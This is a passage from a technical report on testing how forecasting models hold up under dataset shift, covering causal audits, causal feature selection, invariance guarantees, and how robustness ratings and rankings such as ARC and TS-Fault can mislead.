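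The true effects depended heavily on the other damage present. Impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, lowered the accuracy of the neural network ResNet50 by 29 points when it was the only damage. In two of the graphs, where other kinds of damage were also present, it lowered accuracy by 7 and 12 points, probably because the other damage had already made many images unrecognisable. A forecasting test that applies one fault at a time could misjudge the harm in the same way, because sensors and networks often fail together.

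The audit also seemed to tolerate mistakes in the graph. Removing up to four arrows at random increased the average error by only about 0.4 points. But a random graph of this kind has only five arrows on average (own calculation), so the small increase probably means that the simulated data had little confounding. Drenkow and colleagues also kept the list of factors complete, so they didn't test what happens when a common cause is missing.

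The study did not include a forecasting model, but a grid operator could run the same kind of audit if it had logs of temperature, battery voltage and network traffic at each sensor. Drenkow and colleagues had to simulate their images partly because public collections rarely keep similar records of the camera settings.

### The worst small change in one mechanism

An audit measures the effect of conditions that have already occurred. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) uses existing data to estimate how the error would change if one mechanism changed slightly. The method resembles the worst-case subsamples of Subbaswamy and colleagues, but the tester limits how far the mechanism can move instead of choosing a subsample size. In the paper's example of hospital laboratory tests, the worst small subsample is a group no hospital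 would ever see, containing only healthy patients who had the test and sick patients who didn't.

The invented electricity example, in which schools close more often in cold weather and the average error is 4.7 percent, shows how the method works. Let C be 1 if schools are closed and 0 if they are open, and let Z be the weather. The tester shifts the closure mechanism by an amount δ, which here stands for the size of the shift:

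log-odds of closure given Z = η(Z) + δ,

where η(Z) is the current value. This multiplies the odds of closure by e^δ in both kinds of weather and leaves the weather itself unchanged. For small shifts, the average error R is approximately

E_δ[R] ≈ E[R] + aδ + ½bδ²,

where a is the average covariance between error and closure among days with the same weather, and b is the same average with (C − E[C | Z])² in place of C. The tester can estimate both from existing data. Here a = 0.51 and b = 0.24.

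| δ | Odds of closure multiplied by | Approximate error | Exact error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.70% | 4.70% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 5.33% | 5.31% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 6.20% | 5.97% |
| 3 | 20 | 7.31% | 6.48% |

The approximation is excellent for the smallest shift but useless for the largest. At δ = 3, it gives a higher error than the 7 percent that would result if schools closed every day.

With two kinds of weather, the tester can compute the exact answer without an approximation. The approximation becomes useful when many mechanisms can change at once, because a computer can use it to find the worst combination quickly. Thams and colleagues tried this on a network that predicts gender from artificial images of faces, with 31 adjustable parameters for features such as baldness and lipstick. The network's accuracy was 91.2 percent on the original data and 87.4 percent under the worst small shift they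 found with the approximation. A direct search that reweighted the data took about 200 times as long and found a milder shift, with an accuracy of 88.9 percent. When the limit on the size of the shift was four times as large, the shifts found with the approximation lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points on average.

Thams and colleagues point out that the same formulas can be applied even if the tester divides the data in a way that makes no causal sense. In the school example, suppose the tester doubles the share of days with closures from 20 to 40 percent but keeps the same mix of weather among days with closures and among days without them. Because most closures happen on cold days, the share of cold days rises from 50 to 56 percent, as if closing schools made the weather colder. The average error is then 5.65 percent, instead of the 5.4 percent that results from doubling the closures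 within each kind of weather (own calculation). The tester can avoid this mistake by knowing that weather affects closures and not the other way round.

Thams and colleagues also warn that a low worst-case error can give false confidence if the tester leaves out the mechanism that later changes.

### Where the graph comes from

The person who writes a data generator knows its causal graph, and an engineer may know which meters share a cable. For other data, the tester might try causal discovery, which infers the graph's arrows from the recorded series.

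*Causal-discovery-based root-cause analysis and its application in time-series prediction error diagnosis* (Yokoyama, Shingaki et al., 2024) uses a causal graph discovered from data to explain unusually large forecast errors. In a simulation, a large disturbance to one variable affected a second variable and the target. Five standard attribution methods almost never identified the original source, and most attributed the error to the second variable, which was the better predictor of the target. The graph-based method identified the source correctly, but it performed poorly when the disturbance was small or when the disturbed variable had no effect on the target. The second limitation matters for robustness because a forecasting model may rely on an input that correlates with the outcome without affecting it.

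The graph in that simulation was small, and the discovery method had 10,000 samples. *CausalCompass* (Yi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven discovery methods under harder conditions. It generated series with 10 or 15 variables and up to 1,000 steps, then introduced eight complications, including hidden common causes, measurement error, missing values, and trends with seasonal cycles. In more than 110,000 runs, no method was best throughout, but the best results usually came from methods based on neural networks.

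Trends and seasonal cycles were among the changes that reduced accuracy most. They made every method markedly less accurate when the true relations were linear, and when the relations were nonlinear, they did the same to most of the methods designed for such relations. This matters because many of the series forecasters work with have a trend, a seasonal cycle or both.

Changing the units of the data can also change the causal graph that a method infers. When Yi and colleagues rescaled each nonlinear series to run from 0 to 1, all four neural methods became much less accurate, although rescaling doesn't change what causes what. Another method, NTS-NOTEARS, did poorly on the raw data but well once each series had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

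The main results are also optimistic, because Yi and colleagues tuned each method using the true graph, which no one has in practice. The methods ranked much the same when each kept one setting across all conditions, but choosing that setting also required the true graphs. Yi and colleagues advise against relying on a graph from a single method and recommend checking it with experts and against other methods and settings.

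A tester can follow this advice by repeating an audit with several plausible graphs, which takes little extra computation because the forecasting model doesn't have to run again. If the estimated effects differ widely, the data alone are not enough to determine how robust the model is. Even if the estimates agree, all the graphs may omit the same hidden common cause.

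## Whether reliance on causes predicts robustness

A buyer could use a causal graph to check whether a model's inputs are causes of the target, instead of testing the model under many changes. Causes should keep their effects when other parts of a system change, so a model that predicts from causes should stay accurate.

Suppose a grid operator estimates current electricity demand before the meter readings arrive. It knows the temperature, which affects demand, and the wholesale price, which demand affects. New market rules could change how the price responds to demand, but people would still turn on their heating in the cold. A model that uses only the temperature would therefore be just as accurate under the new rules.

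### Invariance and the worst case

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, describe the assumption behind this argument. Given all of its direct causes, the target must have the same distribution after an intervention on any variable except the target itself. If C is the full set of direct causes, and e and e′ are two environments, such as the old market rules and the new ones, then

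P_e(Y | C) = P_e′(Y | C).

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen used this assumption in 2016 to search for causes. Their method, invariant causal prediction, searches data from several environments for sets of inputs whose relation to the target is the same in every environment. It keeps only the inputs that belong to every such set. If the environments are too similar, many sets pass and share few inputs. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, note that the method often returns no inputs.

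A worst-case guarantee follows from invariance. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) credits it to Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2018). Let X be the inputs that are not causes, and let Q range over all the distributions that can arise while the mechanism behind Y stays the same. If the noise in Y is additive, then for every predictor f,

max_Q E_Q[(Y − E[Y | C])²] ≤ max_Q E_Q[(Y − f(C, X))²].

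The reason is that one of the possible shifts turns X into pure noise. Under that shift, no predictor can beat the one that uses only C, and that predictor has the same error under every other shift. But the guarantee covers only worst-case error, so a model that also uses X could still be more accurate under every shift that actually occurs.

### One cause and one effect

Let X₁ be the temperature, Y the demand and X₂ the price, all measured from their averages in suitable units:

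Y = X₁ + N₁

X₂ = gY + N₂.

X₁ and the two noise terms are independent and have variance 1. The number g is the strength of the price's response to demand. If g = 1 in the training data, the best predictor is (X₁ + X₂)/2. When g changes, its mean squared error is

[(1 − g)² + (2 − g)² + 1] / 4.

| g | (X₁ + X₂)/2 | X₁ alone | Best predictor for that g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 (training) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
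| 0.5 | 0.875 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 3.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The predictor that uses both inputs is more accurate for any g between about 0.38 and 2.62. The operator would still do better to use the price even if the price's response to demand halved or doubled. The causal guarantee helps only if the response nearly vanishes, reverses or becomes much stronger.

The robustness ratio does not show which predictor has the lower error. At g = 0.5, the predictor with both inputs still has the lower error, but its ratio is 1.75, compared with 1 for the predictor that uses only X₁.

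The last column assumes that the operator knows the new g and can use (X₁ + gX₂)/(1 + g²). At g = −1, the price is as informative as it was in training, but it now falls when demand rises. The causal predictor doesn't use that information, so its error is twice as large as it needs to be.

### Compromises

Anchor regression, which Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen, Bühlmann and Peters published in 2021, lets the analyst choose a point between these extremes. It needs an anchor A, a variable that disturbs the system from outside and varies within the training data, such as the region. The method splits each residual into the part that a linear function of A can predict and the rest, and minimises

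E[(rest)²] + γ E[(part predicted by A)²].

With γ = 1, anchor regression is ordinary regression. A larger γ puts more weight on errors that vary with the anchor. The fitted model has the lowest worst-case error for shifts in the same directions as those in the training data and up to √γ times as large.

Suppose g stays at 1, but a regional levy adds an amount s to the price. In the training data, s is 1 in half of the regions and −1 in the others. Anchor regression then gives the price a weight of 1/(2 + γ) and the temperature the remaining weight. These are the squared errors for other values of s:

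| Size of s | Ordinary regression (γ = 1) | Anchor regression (γ = 4) | X₁ alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.56 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 5 | 3.33 | 1.42 | 1 |

With γ = 4, the method is the best choice for someone who expects shifts up to twice as large as those in training. As γ grows, the weight on the price falls towards zero and the predictor approaches X₁ alone.

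Another compromise is to keep the effects that don't shift. Kostin and colleagues give an example in which a target has two causes and two effects. Both causes and one of the effects shift by an amount t, but the mechanism behind the other effect stays the same. The squared error is 1 for a model that uses only the causes and 0.5 for one that adds the stable effect, whatever t is. A model that uses all four variables has an error of 1/3 + t²/9, which is the lowest of the three until t passes about 1.2 standard deviations of the noise. Using only the causes is never the best choice here, but adding the stable effect requires knowing which effect is stable.

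A few outcomes from the new environment can replace some of that knowledge. Kostin and colleagues prove that if two candidate models differ by Δ in squared error, it takes on the order of 1/Δ new observations to benefit reliably from the better one, and no algorithm can do with fewer. Large shifts make Δ large, so it takes few observations to rule out the bad candidates. In their simulation, four new observations were too few for medium-sized shifts, but eight brought the error much closer to that of the stable model. This helps forecasters, who keep learning the outcomes of earlier forecasts, but the theorem requires independent observations, and successive outcomes are rarely independent.

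### Tests on data about people

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) used image datasets to compare methods for generalising to new environments, including invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features that support the same best predictor in every training environment. No method systematically beat ordinary training. In *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) argue that the theory behind such methods assumes many diverse training environments, and that nobody can verify its conditions with only a few.

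Nastl and Hardt tested the inputs instead of the training method. They took 16 classification tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with a natural division into domains. In the diabetes task, for example, the domains were racial groups. They used published research to mark inputs as causal if they almost certainly affect the target, and marked a wider set as arguably causal. They then trained about 42,000 models in one set of domains and tested them in another.

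Models with all inputs had the best accuracy in both the old and new domains on all 16 tasks, up to statistical error. In seven tasks, they also lost significantly less accuracy between domains than models with only causal inputs. Five tasks had inputs that were probably effects of the target, such as high blood pressure when predicting diabetes, and adding them to the causal inputs improved accuracy in the new domains in all five.

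This result is partly due to how little information the causal models had. For hospital mortality, they used 5 of 7,491 inputs. In seven tasks, they did little more than predict the most common answer. This is why they lost less accuracy on hospital mortality, just as a model that always gives the same forecast can look perfectly robust. But the wider set of arguably causal inputs (1,445 for hospital mortality) did not beat the full set on any task either.

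Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the tests did not meet the theory's conditions. On three of the tasks, many inputs labelled causal were among those whose relation to the target changed most between domains, while many other inputs had stable relations to it. They conclude that the causal labels were wrong or that hidden confounders were present. They also simulated data in which the relation between the non-causal inputs and the target reversed. The causal model won on these data, but the simulation's design ensured that it would.

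The two sides disagree less than it seems, because Nastl and Hardt also say that their results contradict only the belief that the theory's assumptions usually hold, not the theory itself. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* explains that a hidden cause is enough to break those assumptions. For example, hot weather raises electricity demand more in a city where most homes have air conditioning. If the model's inputs don't include the share of homes with air conditioning, the relation between temperature and demand will differ from city to city, even though temperature is a cause of demand. If we call an input causal only after finding that its relation to the target is stable, the claim that causal inputs have stable relations to the target becomes true by definition.

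*CAFE* (2026) reports a more favourable result for a system that uses an approximate causal graph to guide the construction of new inputs. (The system is unrelated to the similarly named test for machine unlearning.) When shifts were designed to leave the target's mechanism intact, the system's accuracy fell only a quarter to a third as much as that of the strongest correlation-based methods. On US census data, it kept 91 to 95 percent of its performance in other states and a later year. The graph guided the choice of inputs but did not limit them to causes.

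### Tests in forecasting

A forecaster cannot use the effects of tomorrow's demand as inputs, because they have not happened yet. Inputs from the past can still mislead if they share a cause with that demand or reflect someone's expectations of it.

*Causal Feature Selection for Weather-Driven Residential Load Forecasting* (Zhang, Mirallès and colleagues, 2025) tested whether causal selection helps to forecast household electricity demand in nine regions of Ontario. Three neural networks used a week of history to forecast the next 24 hours. The networks received no weather data, all eight weather variables, five chosen by a correlation-based filter, or three chosen by PCMCI, a causal discovery method for time series. The table shows the average percentage error over the nine regions (own calculation).

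| Weather inputs | GRU | TCN | PatchTST |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.84 | 5.80 | 4.74 |
| All eight | 5.87 | 5.75 | 4.78 |
| Correlation-based filter | 5.69 | 5.70 | 4.73 |
| Causal discovery | 5.52 | 5.64 | 4.59 |

Causal selection gave the lowest average error with every network, though it beat the filter by less than 0.2 percentage points. Switching from GRU to PatchTST reduced the error by about one percentage point. By mean absolute error, causal selection was best in seven regions for GRU, five for PatchTST and four for TCN, where it tied with the filter. These results measure accuracy over ordinary test periods, so they provide little evidence about accuracy under large shifts. PCMCI also kept both air and ground temperature, which are unlikely to be two separate causes of demand.

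In *Multidata Causal Discovery for Statistical Hurricane Intensity Forecasting*, Ganesh S., Tam and colleagues (2025) had a harder selection problem, with 214 possible predictors and 216 Atlantic storms. They tried several thresholds for causal discovery, kept the sets of predictors that worked best on storms left out of training, and tested the resulting linear models on 31 further storms. Causal selection did better than correlation, random-forest importance or no selection, especially for forecasts less than three days ahead. But most of the test storms came from the two years after the training period, and all came from the same ocean. The result is therefore better evidence that causal selection helps avoid overfitting than that it protects against a changed climate.

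The word "causal" also varies in meaning. *Beyond All-to-All* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes a forecaster that sorts its inputs by their place in a causal graph. Its "direct causal" group includes effects of the target variable as well as causes, so the worst-case guarantee does not cover the model.

### Forecasting the effect of a price

A model can use a cause of the outcome and still learn the wrong effect. Crasson, Nabet and Lécuyer (2024), in *Training and Evaluating Causal Forecasting Models for Time-Series*, studied daily ticket sales for passenger trains. A higher price should reduce sales, but the operator raises prices when it expects a train to be popular, so high prices and high sales go together. Two well-tuned models forecast sales accurately at the prices the operator had charged. When the team raised every price for one train by 30 percent, both models predicted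 more sales. For a move to the next possible price, LightGBM predicted a rise in sales in 13 percent of cases, and a neural network called TFT did so in 28 percent. If the company set its prices with these models, prices would no longer follow popularity as they had before, and the forecasts would fail.

The remedy uses three models. One predicts sales Y from the circumstances W without the price, giving m(W). Another predicts the price T the operator would normally charge, giving e(W). The third estimates the effect of price, θ(W), by minimising

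[Y − m(W) − (T − e(W)) · θ(W)]².

Suppose trains of a certain kind usually cost €50 and sell 20 seats a day. One day the price is €60 and 17 seats sell. The price is €10 above normal and sales are 3 below, which suggests that each extra euro reduces sales by 0.3 seats. The train's popularity doesn't distort this estimate because both normal values already account for it. This works only if W includes everything that influences both price and demand.

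Crasson and colleagues used regression discontinuity to check the estimates without relying on the same assumption. They found days when a train's price changed, fitted one line to sales before the change and another to sales after it, and took the jump between the lines as the true effect. This method requires that sales would have continued smoothly without the price change, so they first removed the weekly pattern.

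| Model | Forecast error (RMSE) | Error in price effect (RMSE) | Error in price effect (MAE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.687 | 0.216 | 0.139 |
| TFT | 0.704 | 0.191 | 0.126 |
| Causal TFT, linear | 0.722 | 0.122 | 0.127 |
| Causal iTransformer, linear | 0.750 | 0.120 | 0.126 |

Measured by root mean squared error (RMSE), which gives large misses extra weight, the best causal model was 37 percent closer to the estimated effects than the ordinary TFT, but its mean absolute error was practically the same. The causal models therefore seem to avoid a few very bad estimates rather than improve the typical one, though their ordinary forecasts were slightly worse. On hospital data, where the actions were drugs and mechanical ventilation, the best causal TFT's error in the estimated effects was 2 percent lower than the ordinary TFT's one hour ahead and 6 percent lower five hours ahead. Only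 the gains at four and five hours clearly exceeded the variation between training runs.

The check can mislead if the operator raises a price because bookings have just surged, since demand then changes at the same time as the price and the jump combines both effects. It also tests only price changes that the operator chose to make, so it cannot confirm forecasts for prices far outside the usual range.

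### A theorem about robustness to every shift

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, approach the question from the other side. They ask what a decision-maker must know if it does well under a very wide range of shifts, and prove that it must have learned a causal model of the data-generating process. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The decision does not affect the parts of the environment that determine the payoff. Forecasts meet this condition if nobody acts on them in a way that changes the outcome.
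- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves.
- The shifts include every local intervention on every variable, observed or not, and every random mixture of these. A local intervention changes a variable by a fixed rule, such as setting it to zero or adding 5.
- The decision-maker's regret, its shortfall from the best possible policy for each shift, is small under all of them.

The decision-maker may know which shift has occurred. Knowing this makes its task easier, so the theorem also covers decision-makers that have to work out the shift for themselves.

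The proof recovers the causal model from the points at which the best decision changes. Suppose a forecaster scores a point for correctly saying whether demand will exceed a limit. A tester announces that the temperature will be set to −10°C with probability p, and that otherwise demand will be held below the limit. If q is the probability that demand exceeds the limit at −10°C, the forecaster should answer yes when pq is above one half. If it switches from no to yes at p = 0.625, then q must be 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. The tester has learned the effect of setting the temperature to −10°C just by watching the forecasts.

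With no regret, such questions reveal the whole causal model behind the payoff, except in finely tuned environments where a variable's influence cancels out. With a small regret, they reveal an approximation that may miss weak causal links, and its errors grow in proportion to the regret. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions under all these shifts.

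Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the theorem in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment, such as setting ticket prices. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves related results for decision-makers that do well on average rather than under every shift.

A forecaster that is robust in Richens and Everitt's sense uses effects as well as causes, and reweights them correctly when the system changes. The theorem is therefore not a reason to use only causes as inputs. In the demand example, the predictor that uses X₁ alone has a regret of 0.5 at g = −1, because a forecaster adjusted for the reversal could halve the error by giving the price a negative weight. Robustness here means staying close to the best possible forecast, whereas the worst-case guarantee only limits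 the error.

The theorem also does not imply that a model that passes a few robustness tests has learned a causal model, because no real test covers every intervention on every variable. Chronos-2 is probably far from meeting the theorem's condition, since it did no better in Thumm and colleagues' experiment when it was given information about an intervention.

### What a model's inputs reveal

If a model's forecasts don't move when a tester changes only the price, then a change that affects only the price cannot make them worse. This conclusion doesn't require a causal graph. If the forecasts do move, the model is exposed to changes in the relationship between price and demand, but that exposure may be worth having, as it was in the demand example for every g between 0.38 and 2.62.

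Knowing that an input is a cause is less informative. The train models used the price, a cause of sales, but got the sign of its effect wrong. To rely on invariance, a buyer would also need to know that the model has learned the right effect, that no important cause is missing, and that the mechanism that produces the target will stay the same.

Relying on causes can make a model more fragile when the data are faulty. Suppose the thermometer in the demand example reads 2 units too high, with g still at 1. The squared error of X₁ alone rises from 1 to 5, a robustness ratio of 5. The squared error of (X₁ + X₂)/2 rises from 0.5 to 1.5, a ratio of 3, because this predictor gives the thermometer only half as much weight. Although the causal predictor is the safer choice if market rules might be rewritten, it is the worse one if the thermometer might fail.

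A list of inputs is therefore most useful for planning tests. The tester can use it to choose which links to break and, with an artificial generator, can then change g directly and measure the error.

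## Whether robustness can be given one comparable rating

In the stock experiment, Lakkaraju and colleagues published more than 300 raw robustness scores (own calculation) for eleven systems, and few buyers will read them all. A rating replaces such numbers with a grade from a small set of levels. ARC, their rating method, grades each system from 1 (best) to 3, but separately for each score and each perturbation. When zeros are introduced into the price data, for example, Chronos gets grade 1 on some scores and grade 3 on others. Anyone who wants one overall rating still has to combine the grades.

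### How ARC turns raw scores into grades

ARC sorts the systems by raw score and splits the sorted list into groups of equal size, one for each grade. If the systems don't divide evenly, the first groups each get one extra, so eleven systems and three grades give groups of four, four and three. The table shows the result for PIE%, which measures how much matching changes the estimated effect of the perturbation. Here the perturbation is the drop to zero, and industry is the confounder. The last column leaves out the deliberately biased baseline (own calculation).

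| System | PIE% | Grade | Grade without the biased baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini with plot | 437.28 | 1 | 1 |
| Vision transformer, 2000–2014 | 539.98 | 1 | 1 |
| Vision transformer, 2020–2022 | 609.44 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini, numbers only | 1,012.79 | 1 | 1 |
| ARIMA | 1,223.59 | 2 | 2 |
| Phi-3, numbers only | 1,586.51 | 2 | 2 |
| Phi-3 with plot | 2,003.93 | 2 | 2 |
| Random | 4,109.55 | 2 | 3 |
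| Chronos | 4,111.33 | 3 | 3 |
| MOMENT | 4,176.43 | 3 | 3 |
| Biased | 5,237.52 | 3 | – |

The random baseline gets a better grade than Chronos because its PIE% score is 1.78 lower. Despite its name, PIE% is an amount in cents, so the two scores differ by less than two cents. Yet the random baseline and Phi-3 with plots both get grade 2, although the latter's score is about $21 lower.

Without the biased baseline, ten systems remain, in groups of four, three and three. The random baseline then falls to grade 3, although its forecasts have not changed. A supplier could exploit this by adding two very poor systems to the original eleven, which would make the groups five, four and four and lift Chronos from grade 3 to grade 2.

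When a tester rates only one system, ARC gives it grade 1 if its raw score is exactly 0 and grade 3, the worst, otherwise. Gemini with plots, the best of the eleven systems here, would therefore get grade 3 if rated alone. The same score can also get different grades in different tests. The biased baseline has a WRS of 6.9 between companies under every perturbation, and it gets grade 3 in every test except the one for missing values, where only two different scores occurred and so no system could get a 3.

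Dividing models into equal groups can also give them different grades because of noise. The black pixel did no measurable harm to either vision transformer, but their estimated effects with industry as the confounder ($4.67 and $6.38) put one in grade 1 and the other in grade 2. Models with very different errors can also share a grade. Gemini with plots, which has a scaled error (MASE) of 10.37 on clean data, is in grade 3 with the biased baseline, whose error is 947.56.

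This kind of grade shows where a system ranks within one particular collection. Even if all eleven systems were excellent, three of them would still get the worst grade.

### Why buyers want a rating, and what the user study tested

A better grouping rule could avoid most of these problems, for instance by fixing the limits of each grade in advance, so the case for ratings doesn't depend on ARC's rule. A buyer has to choose one model and will therefore rank the models somehow, even if only by guessing. Many buyers have neither the staff nor the time to test eleven systems.

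An outside tester can rate a model even if the supplier keeps the code and training data secret, because the tester only needs to submit inputs and record forecasts. Lakkaraju and colleagues argue that such third-party ratings would help users make informed decisions. One test could also serve many buyers, and publishing the result would give the supplier a reason to fix weaknesses.

To see whether ratings make comparison easier, Lakkaraju and colleagues recruited 26 people from universities and industry. Participants saw graphs of six systems' residuals, with the mean and standard deviation of the errors. They ranked the systems themselves and rated how easy this was, from 1 (most difficult) to 5. They then saw ARC's ranking and rated how easy the comparison was with its help. They did both for robustness to zeros, robustness to halved prices, and fairness, here meaning similar errors across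 industries.

| Comparison | Ease with graphs | Ease with ARC's ranking | p-value | Correlation with users' rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to zeros | 2.69 | 3.23 | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| Robustness to halved prices | 2.65 | 3.08 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Fairness | 2.54 | 2.92 | 0.12 | 0.73 |

Lakkaraju and colleagues used a significance threshold of 0.1 and concluded that the rankings made robustness easier to compare, but that the result for fairness was not significant. Their tests were one-sided, and two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values. The study also converted ARC's grades into rankings before showing them, so it did not test the three-level grades themselves.

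Even a clear gain in ease would be weak evidence that a ranking is right. People find a question easier once someone gives them an answer, even a wrong one. Participants also always saw the graphs first, so they knew the systems better by the time they saw the ranking. Giving a second group a shuffled ranking would have shown how much of the gain depends on ARC's ranking being correct. Participants did rate the rankings' accuracy, and the order of the questions implies average ratings of 2.8 to 2.9, slightly below the middle of the scale.

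The correlations are closer to a test of validity. The correlation of 0.91 for zeros shows that ARC ranks the systems much as people do when they look at the same residuals, but it can't show whether either ranking predicts which system will handle future faults best.

Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest that agreement was weak for halved prices because this damage is harder to see. It may also have been weak because ARC's own ranking is less reliable for halved prices. With industry as the confounder, the estimated effects for the nine real systems range from $5 to $88 for zeros but only from $3 to $17 for halved prices, so noise could change their order more easily.

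A stronger validation would rate the systems on one set of faults, then check whether the better-rated systems lost less accuracy when new faults occurred.

### Different summaries give different orders

The order of the models could depend on how the tester summarises the raw scores, even if those scores were perfectly accurate. *TS-Fault*, which tests 21 models under four kinds of fault, allows a direct check because it publishes several summaries of the same forecasts. The table ranks some of its models from 1 (most robust) to 21. The first two columns of ranks were calculated for this report from the published values.

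| Model | By average robustness ratio | By absolute rise in error | By median relative degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| FEDformer | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| N-BEATS | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Naive | 8 | 18 | 4 |
| DLinear | 14 | 9 | 20 |
| iTransformer | 17 | 11 | 21 |
| Moirai | 19 | 19 | 10 |
| TimesFM | 21 | 20 | 18 |

The robustness ranking changes with the summary used. TimesFM is the least robust model by the average ratio, and iTransformer is the least robust by the median. N-BEATS and FEDformer swap places between the ratio and the absolute rise. The naive forecast ranks 4th, 8th or 18th across the three summaries. But LSTM, GRU and TCN, three older types of network, take the first three places under all of them.

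*TS-Fault* prefers the median because a few extreme results can dominate an average. This is usually sensible, but half of the benchmark's configurations come from two fault modes that do almost no harm, and the other half from two that usually do enormous harm. The median falls roughly where the two halves meet, so it depends mainly on the worst of the mild results and the mildest of the severe ones. Adding another harmless fault mode would pull the medians towards zero, while another severe one would push many of them into the thousands of percent.

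The mix of datasets also matters. On electricity load, the robustness ratio is 116 for NLinear, a simple linear model, and 914 for iTransformer. On another energy dataset, the ratio is 230 for NLinear and 145 for iTransformer.

A published rating can also influence what developers build. *TS-Fault* argues that leaderboards for clean accuracy lead researchers to optimise it and neglect robustness. But if a rating were based only on the robustness ratio, developers could improve their rating by making a model ignore its input.

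### Dominance and weights

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. A buyer who cares only about those measures can drop the dominated model without deciding how much each measure matters.

This can shorten a list considerably. Take the average squared error on clean data and the average squared error under faults in *TS-Fault*. Only two of the 21 models are not dominated (own calculation):

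| Model | Clean error | Error under faults | Robustness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-BEATS | 0.449 | 21.59 | 54.6 |
| GRU | 0.680 | 0.775 | 1.14 |
| LSTM (dominated by GRU) | 0.733 | 0.780 | 1.07 |

LSTM ranks first by robustness ratio, but GRU has a lower average error both with and without faults. The difference in error under faults is tiny, so the main reason to prefer GRU is its lower error without faults.

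In the stock experiment, Gemini with plots has better averages than Chronos on all three of ARC's scores, though only by 0.02 for WRS. This also holds if we use only the tests that both systems took with clean prices, zeros and halved prices (own calculation). But Chronos has the lower average forecast error, with a MASE of 4.67 against 5.76 for Gemini, so neither system is better on every measure once accuracy is included.

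ARIMA has the best WRS but the largest perturbation effect of the real models, so it neither dominates nor is dominated by either version of Gemini. Numbers-only Gemini dominates the other eight systems (own calculation). ARC's three average scores therefore narrow the eleven systems to three, and no calculation on those scores alone can narrow them further.

To choose among the three, the buyer has to decide how much a lower perturbation effect is worth compared with smaller differences between companies and industries. Weights express this decision. Suppose a rating agency gives WRS a weight of three quarters, gives the perturbation effect a quarter and leaves out PIE%. The scores have different units, so the agency must also put them on a common scale. It could divide each score by the worst one, or give the best system 0 and the worst 1. The combined scores are then as follows, with lower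 values better (own calculation):

| System | Divided by the worst score | Best = 0, worst = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| Gemini, numbers only | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Gemini with plot | 0.63 | 0.38 |

With the same raw scores and stated weights, numbers-only Gemini gets the best rating on the first scale and ARIMA gets the best on the second. The second scale stretches the differences in WRS more than those in the perturbation effect, which in practice gives WRS more weight. An agency can therefore publish its weights without disclosing an important value judgement contained in the scaling.

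### What Arrow's theorem rules out

An agency might try to avoid scaling by ranking the models separately on each test and combining the rankings. This resembles an election in which the tests are the voters and the models are the candidates. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with at least three candidates and at least two voters, no rule for combining rankings can satisfy all of these conditions:

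- The rule produces a complete and consistent order for every possible set of rankings.
- If every voter ranks A above B, so does the combined order.
- The combined order of A and B depends only on how the voters order A and B, so it doesn't change when C enters or leaves.
- No single voter decides every comparison regardless of the others.

An average rank breaks the third condition, and the published results of *TS-Fault* contain an example. The table gives four models' robustness ratios on each dataset.

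| Dataset | TimesNet | Nonstationary Transformer | N-BEATS | NLinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 56.2 | 131.1 | 93.6 | 202.5 |
| ETTh2 | 72.4 | 67.4 | 39.5 | 110.8 |
| ETTm1 | 157.7 | 171.9 | 43.8 | 154.7 |
| ETTm2 | 111.7 | 119.0 | 57.1 | 229.8 |
| Electricity | 424.5 | 91.6 | 38.5 | 115.6 |
| Weather | 27.5 | 25.3 | 55.0 | 39.0 |

TimesNet and the Nonstationary Transformer each have the lower ratio on three datasets, so they tie when only these two are compared. Adding N-BEATS puts TimesNet ahead, with an average rank of 2.17 against 2.33, because N-BEATS falls between the two models on ETTh1 and moves the Nonstationary Transformer down one place. Adding NLinear instead puts the Nonstationary Transformer ahead, with 1.67 against 1.83 (own calculation), because NLinear falls between them on electricity load and moves TimesNet down one place.

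Some combined rankings can still be useful, because the theorem only rules out a method that works for every possible set of rankings. Real tests may rank models similarly enough to avoid the problem. For example, GRU has a lower ratio than TimesFM on all six datasets, so TimesFM could not come out ahead by average rank, whichever third model was included. The problem arises when models perform similarly or have different strengths, which is also when a buyer most needs help comparing them.

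The theorem also covers only rules that use rankings. If an agency averages the ratios themselves, the order of any two models never depends on a third. The averages are 141.7 for TimesNet and 101.1 for the Nonstationary Transformer. But half of TimesNet's total comes from electricity load, and removing that dataset reverses the order, with averages of 85.1 and 102.9 (own calculation). Using the ratios satisfies the third condition, but the agency must again decide how much each test should count.

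### Profiles by fault type

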